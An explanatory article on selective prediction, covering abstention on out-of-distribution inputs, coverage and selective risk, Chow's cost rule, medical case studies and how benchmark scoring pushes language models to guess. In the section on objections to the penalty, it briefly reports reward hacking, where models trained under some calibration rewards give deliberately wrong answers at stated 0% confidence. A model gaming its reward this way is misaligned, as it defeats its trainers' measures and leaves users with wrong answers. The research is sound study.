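# Selective prediction: letting machine learning models abstain on inputs unlike their training data

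## What it means for a model to abstain, and why unfamiliar inputs call for it

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model decline to answer, or *abstain*. The case then goes to a *fallback*, which may be a person, another test, a stronger model, or a safe default such as bringing a car to a stop. A model abstains because its answer may be wrong, whereas a chatbot refuses a harmful request even though its answer might be correct. When the answers are labels, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", the technique is called selective classification or, in many older papers, classification with a reject option.

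Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give lung scans as an example of where abstaining matters. COVID-19 leaves visible signs in many scans, but a model trained only on data from before 2019 had no COVID-19 scans to learn from. For that model, a COVID-19 scan is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one unlike the inputs in its training data. An ordinary classifier still returns one of its labels, because it has no other kind of output.

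Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues at Google ran something close to this experiment in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (2021). They trained a system to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, using about 250,000 images from hospitals in five Indian cities, none of them from COVID-19 patients. On new images from the same hospitals, it reached an AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the chance that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the task was to separate patients with and without COVID-19 in two Illinois datasets, the AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.65. At a setting that kept false alarms rare, the system flagged only 23% and 17% of the COVID-positive images in those datasets as abnormal.

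Those figures somewhat understate the system's performance. Many of the COVID-negative patients had other abnormalities, which the system was right to flag, and its AUC for detecting any abnormality was 0.86 in both datasets. Some infected patients may also have had no visible abnormality on their X-rays. Still, at that setting the system labelled roughly four in five infected patients "normal", and it had no output to indicate that an X-ray was unlike its training data.

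### Score, threshold, coverage and selective risk

A selective predictor consists of an ordinary model plus a score and a threshold. The *score* is a number that ranks inputs by how far the model's answer is to be trusted. The simplest choice is the probability that the model gives to its top label. The *threshold* is the score below which the model abstains. Write f for the model, s for the score and τ for the threshold. Then for an input x:

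- if s(x) ≥ τ, the output is f(x);
- if s(x) < τ, the model abstains.

Some researchers use the same arithmetic but reverse the score, so that a high score means high risk and the model answers only below the threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decision systems built from language models, uses this convention.

Two numbers describe how such a predictor performs, and their standard definitions come from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). *Coverage* is the share of inputs the model answers, or P(s(x) ≥ τ). *Selective risk* is the error rate among the inputs it answers, or P(f(x) ≠ y | s(x) ≥ τ), where y is the right answer. *Selective accuracy* is one minus selective risk.

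Here are ten invented inputs in order of score. The last three columns show the result of setting the threshold at each row's score, so that the model answers that row's input and every one above it.

| Input | Score | Model's answer | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
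| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.82 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.59 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

If the model answers all ten inputs, it makes three errors. With the threshold at 0.70, it abstains on inputs 8, 9 and 10 and makes one error on the other seven. The drawback is that it would have answered input 9 correctly.

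Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Risk can rise as coverage falls. Here, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers coverage to 40% but increases selective risk to 25%, because input 4 is a mistake with a high score. A perfect score would have put all three mistakes at the bottom of the table, allowing 70% coverage with no errors. An uninformative score would leave the risk around 30% at any coverage. The risk at a given coverage therefore depends on how the score ranks the inputs, and confident mistakes like input 4 are the main concern when inputs are unfamiliar.

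### Where the idea comes from

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of them smudged or degraded. It treated reading a character as a decision, where the aim is either to minimise the expected loss or to minimise errors with the share of characters the machine may reject held fixed. The best rule is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely label falls below a cut-off. A second paper by Chow, in 1970, worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off against each other.

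Chow's solution assumes that the designer fully knows the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption and studied what guarantees are possible from a finite sample, in the idealised case of noise-free labels. They found that most earlier work had added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method, with little theory about the best achievable trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv then extended the approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user sets a tolerable error rate, and their method looks for the highest coverage within that limit.

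All of this work assumes that inputs at deployment come from the same source as the training sample. Medicine gave reason to doubt this assumption almost from the start. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on data from elsewhere. Research on abstention and research on changed data stayed separate for a surprisingly long time, and in 2021 Kalai and Kanade still described the theory covering both as relatively thin.

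### How deployment data can differ from training data

Researchers sort the changes by what moves: the inputs x, the answers y, or the link between them.

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compares three collections of intensive care records used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements tracked over time differed strongly in their average, spread, minimum and maximum. Comparing inputs this way can show that they differ, but not that the right answer for a given patient stays the same, which is usually an assumption.

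A *label shift* changes how common each answer is, while cases with the same answer go on looking alike. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. Suppose a mass has an appearance that is equally common among malignant and benign cases. Under a pure label shift its chance of being malignant would be 46% at Duke and 26% at Emory, for the very same image. So a label shift also changes the odds for individual inputs, wherever the input alone doesn't settle the matter. (The real sites differed in other ways too. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, for instance.)

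Sometimes the right answer for the same input changes, which is called *conditional shift*. Lasko and colleagues cite a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, whose performance dropped at a new site at least in part because the data there used a more careful definition of sepsis. Treatment can have a similar effect. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* points out that a hospital that intervenes early will see fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state. Conditional shift is hard to handle by abstaining because the model computes its score from the input, which looks the same as before, so the score doesn't drop. Detecting the shift requires labelled cases from the new site.

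An input can also belong to a *new class*, one the model has no label for, as COVID-19 was in 2020. *CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a chest X-ray model on three diseases plus "no disease", after removing every image that showed any of six other conditions. The model still found the diseases it had trained on when one of the six was also present, but when one of the six appeared alone, it tended to report "no disease". Its AUC on those images was only about 0.03 lower than that of a model that had trained on the same images without the labels for the six. Even so, the error is a bad one, because a patient reported to have no disease is sent home.

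### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons, ambiguity and novelty, why a model can be unreliable on an input.

If a shadow on an X-ray turns out to be cancer in half of the patients who have it and a harmless scar in the other half, the case is ambiguous because the X-ray lacks the information needed to tell them apart. More X-rays would only confirm the even split, but a different measurement, such as a biopsy, would help. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the errors of a model that is too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary where the true one curves. More data doesn't fix these errors either. A more flexible model might, though it will often need more data and is more prone to fitting chance patterns in its training set.

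*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives an example of novelty, in which a model that locates organs in MRI scans encounters a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. The scan is unambiguous, but the training data included nobody like this patient. Adding scans of similar patients would fix this, while another hundred thousand ordinary scans would not. Sometimes the data needed does not exist yet, as with scans of COVID-19 in 2018.

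Ambiguous and novel cases need different remedies. An ambiguous case stays ambiguous as long as the model gets the same measurements, whereas a novel case reflects a gap in the training data that somebody could perhaps fill. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstention should not become an excuse for leaving such gaps unfilled.

Ambiguous and novel inputs also need different signals. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a task with two labels. The method tests each label separately against past examples. An input is ambiguous if both labels remain plausible and novel if neither does. A model whose two probabilities must add up to one cannot assign a low probability to both labels.

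### The argument for safety

The case for abstaining starts from the fact, which Kalai and Kanade call well known, that no method can guarantee accuracy on arbitrary unfamiliar inputs. If the training data contain no examples from some region of possible inputs, two rules can agree on every training example and still give opposite answers throughout that region. The data don't favour either rule, so any answer the model gives there is wrong under one of them. In Kalai and Kanade's setting, accuracy can be guaranteed if no input is more than a fixed factor more common at deployment than in training, but this condition excludes cases where deployment inputs come from a region missing from training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies systems that learn by imitating an expert, describes the remaining options as assuming some structure in how the data change or giving up on acting everywhere.

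Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) also did not expect any model to cope with an arbitrary change, so in *WILDS* they assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts and supplied training data from several sources for each. In one dataset, the tumour slides for training come from some hospitals and those for testing come from another. Even with this variety in training, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the new sources.

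A model may still do well on inputs for which no guarantee is possible. Nabulsi and colleagues removed all known tuberculosis cases from their training set, and the system still separated tuberculosis patients from others with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97. A rule that abstained on every unfamiliar disease would have withheld those good answers. But COVID-19 was also absent from the training data, and absence alone did not show which of the two diseases the system would handle well.

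A model forced to answer will be right on some unfamiliar inputs and wrong on others, and its output can look the same either way. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) takes its title from an extreme case, in which a chest X-ray classifier receives an image of a knee and reports lung disease. If the classifier had abstained, the image would have gone to a person who could recognize the knee.

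Kompa, Snoek and Beam made this argument for medicine as a whole. A doctor with a puzzling patient asks a colleague, and they want medical models to be able to do something similar by returning "I don't know". Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no such mechanism. To illustrate what those models leave out, they retrained a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of its data and compared two patients with broadly similar average risks. The estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other, so the second patient needs more tests before anyone decides. The doctor would still see the model's answer, along with the warning.

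The alternative to abstaining case by case may be to switch the whole model off. The University of Michigan switched off the Epic sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and still makes predictions for the rest.

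### Three conditions

Abstention makes people safer only if the model's confidence score drops on unfamiliar inputs, the fallback handles those inputs better than the model would have, and the total burden of abstaining is manageable.

Kompa and colleagues write that a properly calibrated model should report high uncertainty on inputs outside its usual range, but models do not always do this in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that interpret satellite images, found that as images became less like the training data, abstaining on the least confident tenth of inputs improved accuracy less and less, until the gain reached zero. For the most overconfident models, abstaining eventually reduced accuracy. Separate detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) tested existing detectors on tables of patient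 data and found that they catch obvious cases but struggle with subtle ones. A knee X-ray among chest X-rays is presumably an obvious case.

The usual fallback when a model abstains is a human expert. In the Google study, radiologists read the same COVID-19 images and marked 55% and 53% of the infected patients' X-rays as abnormal, compared with the system's 23% and 17%. The radiologists also raised more false alarms, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But they still missed nearly half of the infected patients, so a laboratory test was the better fallback for this disease.

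Kalai and Kanade set the penalty for each abstention at a fixed fraction, α, of the penalty for an error, and abstaining can be worthwhile only when α is small enough. It also matters who bears the burden, since the abstentions may fall mostly on one group of patients. That burden can change over time. Michigan's nurses were dealing with a wave of very sick people, and at such a time even accurate alerts can be a burden. Requests for a second look would go to the same staff. A new disease fills a hospital with patients unlike those in the model's training data just when doctors have the least time to take over the model's cases.

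## Deciding whether abstaining is worth its cost

Whenever a model abstains, someone has to look at the case again or the patient has to come back for another test, even when nobody makes a mistake. Chow's rule compares this burden with the expected loss from letting the model answer.

### Chow's rule

Let a right answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost α. Write e(x) for the probability that the model's answer to input x is wrong. Then:

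- answering costs e(x) × 1 + (1 − e(x)) × 0 = e(x) on average;
- abstaining costs α.

So the model should abstain when e(x) > α and answer when e(x) < α. If the model always gives its most likely label, e(x) is one minus that label's probability, so the model should answer when that probability is above 1 − α. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 80%.

With two labels, the top probability is never below 50%. This is why Hendrickx and colleagues require α to be under 0.5 in that case, since above 0.5 even a coin flip has a lower expected penalty than abstaining. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a two-label model abstains if the probability of the positive label lies between α and 1 − α. With α at 0.2, the model predicts the positive label whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the score only has to put each input on the correct side of each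 cut-off.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. Suppose the designer lowers the tolerated error probability from 10% to 9%. Each newly rejected input had a 9% to 10% chance of being misclassified, so the number of errors falls by about 9.5% of the number of new rejections. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without labelled examples.

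All of this holds only if e(x) is the true probability of error. Suppose a model assigns its top label a probability of 98% on a group of unfamiliar scans but is wrong on 30% of them. With α at 0.2, the model answers because its estimated error is only 0.02. The average cost is 0.30 per scan, whereas abstaining would have cost 0.20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the rule inappropriate for estimated probabilities and prefer Tortorella's 2000 method, which sets the thresholds from the costs and the measured rates of hits and false alarms. Measuring those rates requires labelled cases, which are not available at first for a new disease.

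### Unequal errors and an imperfect fallback

Missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a version of Chow's rule that covers this: find the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if even that answer costs more than abstaining. Let p be the probability of disease, and let a miss cost M, a false alarm F and an abstention A. Then:

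- "no disease" costs pM on average;
- "disease" costs (1 − p)F on average;
- abstaining costs A.

The model should report "no disease" when p is below A/M, report "disease" when p is above 1 − A/F, and abstain in between. Suppose one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, so that M = 1 and F = 0.1, and let A = 0.04. The model then reports "no disease" for patients whose risk is under 4%, reports "disease" for those above 60%, and abstains on the rest. It abstains on a patient with a 5% risk, even though it gives "no disease" a probability of 95%, but answers for a patient with a 65% risk. A single threshold on the top probability can't produce both decisions, because any threshold low enough to let the model answer for the second patient would also let it answer for the first. If the model had to answer for everyone, it would switch from "no disease" to "disease" at a risk of about 9%, and abstaining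 would never be worthwhile if A were above about 0.09.

These calculations need numbers for M, F and A. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that people who use such systems usually don't know these values, and looks for ways to control performance on each class separately.

Chow's rule also takes α to be the whole cost of an abstention. In practice the fallback gives an answer too, and that answer may be wrong. If g(x) is the probability that the fallback errs on input x, abstaining costs α + g(x), so the model should abstain only when

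e(x) − g(x) > α.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much better the fallback is than the model on that particular input. For the ambiguous shadow described earlier, a radiologist who reads the same X-ray will also be wrong half the time, so referring the case costs α and gains nothing. A biopsy might be well worth its much higher price.

### Setting a price, an error limit or a coverage target

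Many organisations would rather not put a price on an abstention. Franc and colleagues mention cases where the two costs come in different units, such as patient harm and staff hours. One can instead fix a maximum selective risk and ask for the highest coverage within it, or fix a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the true probabilities are known, all three problems have the same kind of solution: rank the inputs by expected loss, answer those below a cut-off and abstain on those above it. (If many inputs tie exactly at the cut-off, the model may have to answer a random share of them.)

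Suppose a rule answers one input with a 20% chance of error and abstains on an equally common input with a 5% chance. Answering the second and abstaining on the first would lower the error rate without changing coverage, so the original rule couldn't have been the best for any of the three goals.

In the earlier table of ten inputs, with α at 0.3, answering the top seven gives the lowest total loss. One error plus three abstentions comes to 1.9, compared with 3 for answering everything. Maximizing coverage with selective risk no higher than 15% also leads to answering seven, as does minimizing selective risk with coverage of at least 65%.

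A limit on the error rate can allow frequent errors on some inputs, because it applies to the average. Suppose 80% of inputs have a 1% chance of error and the other 20% have a 20% chance. A model that answers everything has an error rate of 4.8%, which satisfies a 5% limit. But answering the harder inputs, where the model is wrong one time in five, makes sense only if an abstention is at least one-fifth as bad as an error. Anyone who sets a limit can do the same calculation and ask whether the implied trade-off is acceptable.

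Abstaining has a cost, α, even when nobody states it. *Act or Defer* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik, 2026) sets a 5% error budget for diagnosing a type of brain tumour. Some patients get a diagnosis from an ordinary stained tissue slide, and the others go on to confirmatory tests. The paper reports fewer molecular tests, which lowers laboratory costs and shortens waits. Both laboratory costs and waiting time are part of α.

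The three approaches also behave differently when the data change. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the cut-off on the probability of error stays the same, and the model abstains more often if more difficult cases arrive. An error limit may require a stricter cut-off. A fixed coverage target is the riskiest choice for unfamiliar data, because the model must keep answering the same share of inputs however difficult they become.

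### A worked example with 10,000 scans

Suppose a model is given 10,000 scans, 9,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar. It is wrong on 4% of the familiar scans and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. It abstains on 5% of the familiar scans and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, chosen at random within each group.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors if the model answers everything | 360 | 300 | 660 |
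| Abstentions | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Errors among the remaining answers | 342 | 60 | 402 |
| Model errors avoided | 18 | 240 | 258 |
| Avoided per abstention | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| New errors if the fallback errs on 10% | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Net errors avoided | −27 | 160 | 133 |
| Net avoided per abstention | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Answering everything costs 660. Abstaining costs 402 + 1,250α, which is lower when α is below 258/1,250, or about 0.21. If the fallback errs on 10% of the cases it receives, those errors add 125 to the cost of abstaining, and α must then be below 133/1,250, or about 0.11, for abstaining to cost less.

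Nearly all of the benefit comes from the unfamiliar scans. Each abstention on a familiar scan avoids only 0.04 errors, and with the imperfect fallback, these abstentions replace 18 model errors with 45 fallback errors. At an α of 0.15 and with a perfect fallback, the safeguard's total cost is about 590. Abstaining on the same 800 unfamiliar scans and answering all the familiar ones would lower it to 540. So a safeguard can pass the test overall even when a third of its abstentions raise the total cost.

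The result also depends on how common unfamiliar scans are. If only 100 of the 10,000 scans were unfamiliar, the model with the same safeguard would abstain on 575 scans to avoid about 44 errors. Most of those abstentions would be on familiar scans, and even with a perfect fallback, the safeguard would be worthwhile only if α were below 0.08. A hospital with few unfamiliar scans could therefore reasonably reject a safeguard that a hospital with more of them needs.

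Assuming random abstention within each kind is pessimistic, because a useful score would pick out the familiar scans that the model is most likely to get wrong. If the 450 familiar abstentions caught 90 errors instead of 18, the limit with a perfect fallback would rise from 0.21 to 0.26. But assuming that the fallback has a 10% error rate on all scans is probably optimistic, since scans that are unfamiliar to the model may also be unfamiliar to the staff. With fallback error rates of 3% on familiar scans and 20% on unfamiliar ones, the limit would be about 0.07.

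A change in the data does not by itself make abstaining worthwhile. Kalai and Kanade give an example in which the training inputs are spread evenly over a range and the deployment inputs all come from its lower half. Deployment inputs are then at most twice as common as they were in training, so the error rate can at most double. If the error rate was 1% in training, answering everything gives an average loss of at most 0.02 per input. If the loss for each abstention, α, is 0.2, abstaining on more than a tenth of the inputs would give a higher average loss than that, even with no errors on the rest.

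### What belongs in α

A realistic α accounts for everything that happens to a case because the model declined it. For an example with invented figures, suppose a hospital values the harm from an average error at €10,000.

- Staff time: a second reading that takes €40 of a radiologist's time adds 0.004.
- Repeat tests: a new scan at €600 adds 0.06, and the extra laboratory tests that Kompa and colleagues suggest have a price too.
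- Delay: a day's wait may do no harm to someone with a slow-growing lump and a great deal to someone with sepsis.
- Lost trust: doctors who see many abstentions on easy cases may stop using the model, or stop reading its warnings. This cost is hard to assign to any single abstention.
- Cases that nobody follows up: if one in ten abstained patients never gets a second reading, and a fifth of those have the disease, each abstention produces 0.02 missed diseases on average. If a miss costs as much as the average error, this adds 0.02.
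- Privacy: an abstention can mean that a person sees data which only a machine would otherwise have processed. Kalai and Kanade warn that this could reveal someone's identity.

The three items with numbers already add up to 0.084, well below the limit of 0.21 for a perfect fallback. If the fallback errs on 10% of its cases, however, the limit is 0.11, which leaves little room for delay and lost trust. The fallback's errors should go into either α or the separate error term, since counting them twice would make abstaining look worse than it is.

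α is also unlikely to stay constant as abstentions increase. The tenth extra case of the day may take ten spare minutes, but the hundredth may delay other patients' care or be read in a hurry.

### Why one α can be wrong for everybody

Hendrickx and colleagues note that the cost of rejection may vary, although most of the literature assumes it is constant. Allowing it to vary is mathematically easy. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost as c(x), a function of the input, and Chow's rule then compares each input's probability of error with c(x).

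Suppose a city hospital has radiologists on duty and sets α at 0.05, while a remote clinic has to send patients on a long journey to see one and sets α at 0.25. A patient at each site has an identical scan, on which the model has a 15% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule, the model abstains when its chance of being wrong exceeds α, so it abstains in the city and answers at the clinic. If the clinic used the city's α, the model would abstain there too, and the patient might get neither an answer from the model nor a reading from a radiologist.

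Using separate values of α minimises the total cost given the fallbacks that exist, but it also gives the model's least reliable answers to the people with the worst access to doctors. I don't think anyone should accept this just because it minimises the total cost, since that calculation treats the lack of a radiologist as fixed. Paying for remote readings would lower α at the clinic and might do more good than any choice of threshold.

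A model should abstain more readily when its errors are irreversible. If it wrongly recommends removing an organ, the operation can't be undone, but if it abstains, the doctors can still operate next week. Suppose such an error does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and an abstention does 0.2 times as much. The model should then abstain whenever its chance of error is above 1%, rather than the 20% that would apply to an ordinary error. Waiting can be irreversible too. A stroke patient may lose the chance of treatment while the case sits in a queue, so the same hospital may need a low α for elective surgery and a high one for emergencies, rather than an average that would be wrong for both.

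### How scoring can reward guessing

So far α has represented a real-world cost. But when developers use scores to train or select a model, its behaviour depends on the cost built into the scoring, which for language models has often favoured guessing over abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why the models keep producing hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods.

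Kalai and colleagues start from tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose such a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows 60 answers and has no idea about the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 10 more right and scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers. On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know".

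To change the incentive, subtract L points for each wrong answer and keep "I don't know" at zero. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty L is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2.) These penalties reproduce Chow's rule. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, or 1/(1 − t), so abstaining loses 1 − t times as many points as an error. Asking for 75% confidence therefore means setting α to 0.25. With a penalty of 1, the expected score of the model with 60 known answers would drop from 60 points to 40 if it guessed the rest.

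Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing this in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A model that is given the penalty can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. If the penalty is hidden, no single policy is best for every value it might take.

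In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. When the prompt stated the scoring, including the penalty for wrong answers, a version of the safeguard scored higher than the model alone for all four models at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, this version chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question.

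### Objections to the penalty

The threshold t is hard to choose because a made-up load limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and no single penalty fits both. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that a stated threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography may contain forty correct statements and two false ones, and a model can express doubt by hedging or asking a question.

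Researchers also disagree about whether to tell the model the scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering. It subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile from 80% confidence, but it gives the products only the questions. Kalai and colleagues would object that this is like marking an exam under rules the students never saw. But people who use such products rarely state a penalty, so hiding the rule gives a better idea of what they will get. Stating the rule tests whether a model can adjust its caution on request. *I-CALM* (2026) does this by putting payoffs in the prompt to influence when an existing model abstains, without retraining it.

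Benchmarks may not be the main reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes guessing to training on human feedback, which can reward confident replies whether or not they are correct. Changing the benchmarks would leave that incentive in place.

Models can also game rewards for honesty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as a number, and reward it both for being right and for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. Without the reward for being right, a model could get full marks by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of gaming with some reward formulas. Accuracy mostly fell, and the models used abstention as a way to be reliably wrong.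 The t/(1 − t) penalty doesn't have this flaw, because a deliberately wrong answer always loses points.

A more practical objection was that models didn't seem able to learn the rule. Wu and colleagues had trained a model with many different values of t and the matching penalties, and its rate of false answers hardly changed with t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training method, which collects a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two wrong answers and two abstentions, the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The model could therefore learn very little about the difference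 between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

He and colleagues removed the division, which exposed a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, reaching 99 points at t = 0.99, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t fixes this. A right answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the break-even point is still t. Because the smaller rewards also weaken the training signal for when to abstain, He and colleagues phase them in during training.

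With these changes, a single small model learned to abstain more often as the stated target rose. Between targets of 10% and 90%, its abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. The penalty makes abstaining the better choice whenever a model's chance of being right is below t, but the model still has to estimate that chance correctly.

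## Choosing the signal that triggers abstention

Nobody can observe the chance that a model is wrong on a single input, so the decision to abstain has to rely on a score that is related to that chance but not equal to it. Most scores measure either how uncertain the model is between its labels or how far the input lies from the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another source. The table below shows counts calculated from their accuracy figures for 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It also shows what two hypothetical detectors would do, one that perfectly recognizes unfamiliar questions and one that perfectly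 recognizes errors.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (SQuAD) | 3,238: the model answers under either detector | 762: only the error detector triggers abstention |
| Unfamiliar question (TriviaQA) | 1,937: the novelty detector wastes an abstention | 2,063: both detectors trigger abstention |

A perfect novelty detector would reach 50% coverage with a selective accuracy of 81%. It would discard 1,937 correct answers and keep 762 wrong ones. Changing its threshold wouldn't help, because it can't distinguish correct SQuAD answers from wrong ones. A perfect error detector would reach 65% coverage with no errors.

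Researchers working on OOD detection have often confused the two aims. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that many researchers say they want to catch a classifier's errors, but grade methods on whether they can tell one dataset from another. This grading penalizes a method for withholding a wrong answer on a familiar input. It's also unclear which inputs should count as unfamiliar, such as a photo of an ape breed missing from the training data of a model that sorts apes from bears. Jaeger and colleagues would grade the score on whether the model's answer was wrong, which has a definite answer. The two aims coincide only when the right answer isn't among the model's labels, since every answer is then an error.

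### The model's own probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw number for each label k, called a logit and written z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The most common score is the highest class probability, s(x) = max p_k. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for finding both errors and unfamiliar inputs. They also warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own. It can still work as a score because it only has to rank inputs, and a model that is far too confident overall can still give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

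A similar signal is the margin, s(x) = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, the gap between the two highest logits. With two labels it ranks inputs exactly as the highest probability does, but with more labels the rankings can differ because the margin ignores every logit below the second-highest. Logits of 4, 2 and −5 give a top probability of 88% and a margin of 2. Logits of 4, 1.5 and 1.5 give a lower top probability, 86%, but a larger margin, 2.5. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, so it can be computed from them without the logits.

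These scores take almost no computation. They work well on ambiguous inputs, where the model splits its probability between labels, but poorly on confident mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. If a dog shares a feature that separates trucks from cars, the model may confidently classify it as a truck. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores of this kind also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

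In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) explain geometrically why the highest predicted probability can miss unusual inputs. One widely used image model describes each image with 768 internal numbers, called features, before computing its logits. The highest probability is a single number, so at any given point in the 768-dimensional feature space, moving in only one direction changes it, to a first approximation. An input can be unusual in the other 767 directions with little effect on that probability.

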